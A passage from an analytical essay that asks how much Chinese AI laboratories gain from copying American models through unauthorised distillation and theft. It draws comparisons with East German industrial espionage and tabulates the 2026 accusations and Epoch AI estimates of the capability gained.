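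*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) uses made-up numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's savings can grow with scale. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at a time, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

With these numbers, a large laboratory whose methods improve sixfold a year would save about nine months by stealing the design. A small laboratory whose methods improve 1.9-fold a year would save less than two months, despite its slower progress. If the design instead gave a threefold saving at every scale, the large laboratory would save seven months and the small one 21.

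The thief that gains the most may therefore not be the one that saves the most time. The East German estimates measure the size of the gain, and a laboratory with many chips should gain at least as much as one with fewer from any method new to both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect a stolen recipe to be worth little without enough computing power, data and engineers.

The main argument against this is that a laboratory near the frontier may already know a stolen method or be about to discover it. This matters more for AI than it did for East German industry, where even the better-placed sectors had little access to Western knowledge. A strong laboratory would gain most from the few secrets it could not learn any other way.

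### Does theft displace research?

East German firms applied for fewer patents when the Stasi delivered more material. Some evidence suggests that copying also replaces AI laboratories' own work. The Zyphra researcher says that Western laboratories pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Zyphra and Chinese laboratories prefer to generate such examples with a better model because it is much cheaper. A laboratory that does this has less reason to build its own network of experts.

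ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may have seen a similar danger, although its reasons are unclear. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that he thought copying would be faster than doing some of the work in-house.

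Chinese laboratories still do a great deal of research. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Its figures for research spending come from the documents both companies published for their January 2026 stock-market listings. DeepSeek has also developed influential methods of its own.

High research spending does not rule out displacement, because the companies might have spent even more without access to American models. Distillation could also increase research by giving a laboratory a model good enough to be worth experimenting with. An economist would need to know how research changed when copying became easier or harder, and nobody seems to have measured this.

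### The scale of unauthorised distillation

Distillation comes closest to being measurable, because American companies can count the exchanges they consider suspicious and researchers can test how much a model improves. But it yields the original model's answers, not the methods used to train it. Toner points out that distillation cannot copy a whole model, and that developers use it mainly to make training data, which lets them speed up or skip some stages of their own work.

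| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28 million responses |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Those four companies, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) |
| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot | "Wide-scale" |

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges in February and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The June figure comes from Ofonagoro's (2026) *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and the OpenAI accusation comes from Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

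The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) make the strongest claim. They write in a joint advisory that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and greatly shortens development. They think the Chinese government probably knew about it. Even on their account, the state may have tolerated private copying rather than ordered it.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, calling the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by the time the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told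 the newspaper that the accusation reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance.

The counts are weak evidence of how much distillation helps. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not show how important it is to Chinese AI as a whole.

### How much capability distillation adds

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the leading models' general abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. The guess is based partly on Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so its effect in that case was at most sixfold.

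Distilling a model takes a modest amount of text. Researchers can distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But some abilities transfer much better than others, according to Epoch AI's figures for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
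|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's ability in mathematics, but on the science test it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A test of mathematics alone would greatly overstate how much of R1's ability the model had acquired.

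If distillation saves a factor of 3 overall, the earlier formula makes it worth four to seven months. Adding this to the average Chinese lag of seven months suggests that Chinese models would be 11 to 14 months behind without distillation. However, that average includes the period before late 2024, when distillation may have been less important. Anthropic claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The two estimates are roughly compatible, but Anthropic would benefit from both policies.

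The Zyphra researcher thinks the effect is smaller, arguing that distilled examples mainly give a model a good start and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek has shown that a model can learn to reason without any such examples, although less efficiently. Toner also doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

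A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model surpasses the original at something, its developer must have used something other than distillation to produce at least the extra ability.

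The benefit also changes quickly. Interconnects argues that Claude was an especially useful teacher model in early 2026 because it was better than other models at long tasks, and that this advantage would shrink within months. An estimate from one year may therefore not hold in the next.

American companies' recent safeguards against distillation could provide better evidence. Economists could compare the progress of laboratories that relied on American models with that of ByteDance, before and after the safeguards took effect. But new American limits on renting chips abroad began in the same period, and ByteDance may already have had more chips, so it would be hard to tell which change had slowed the other laboratories.
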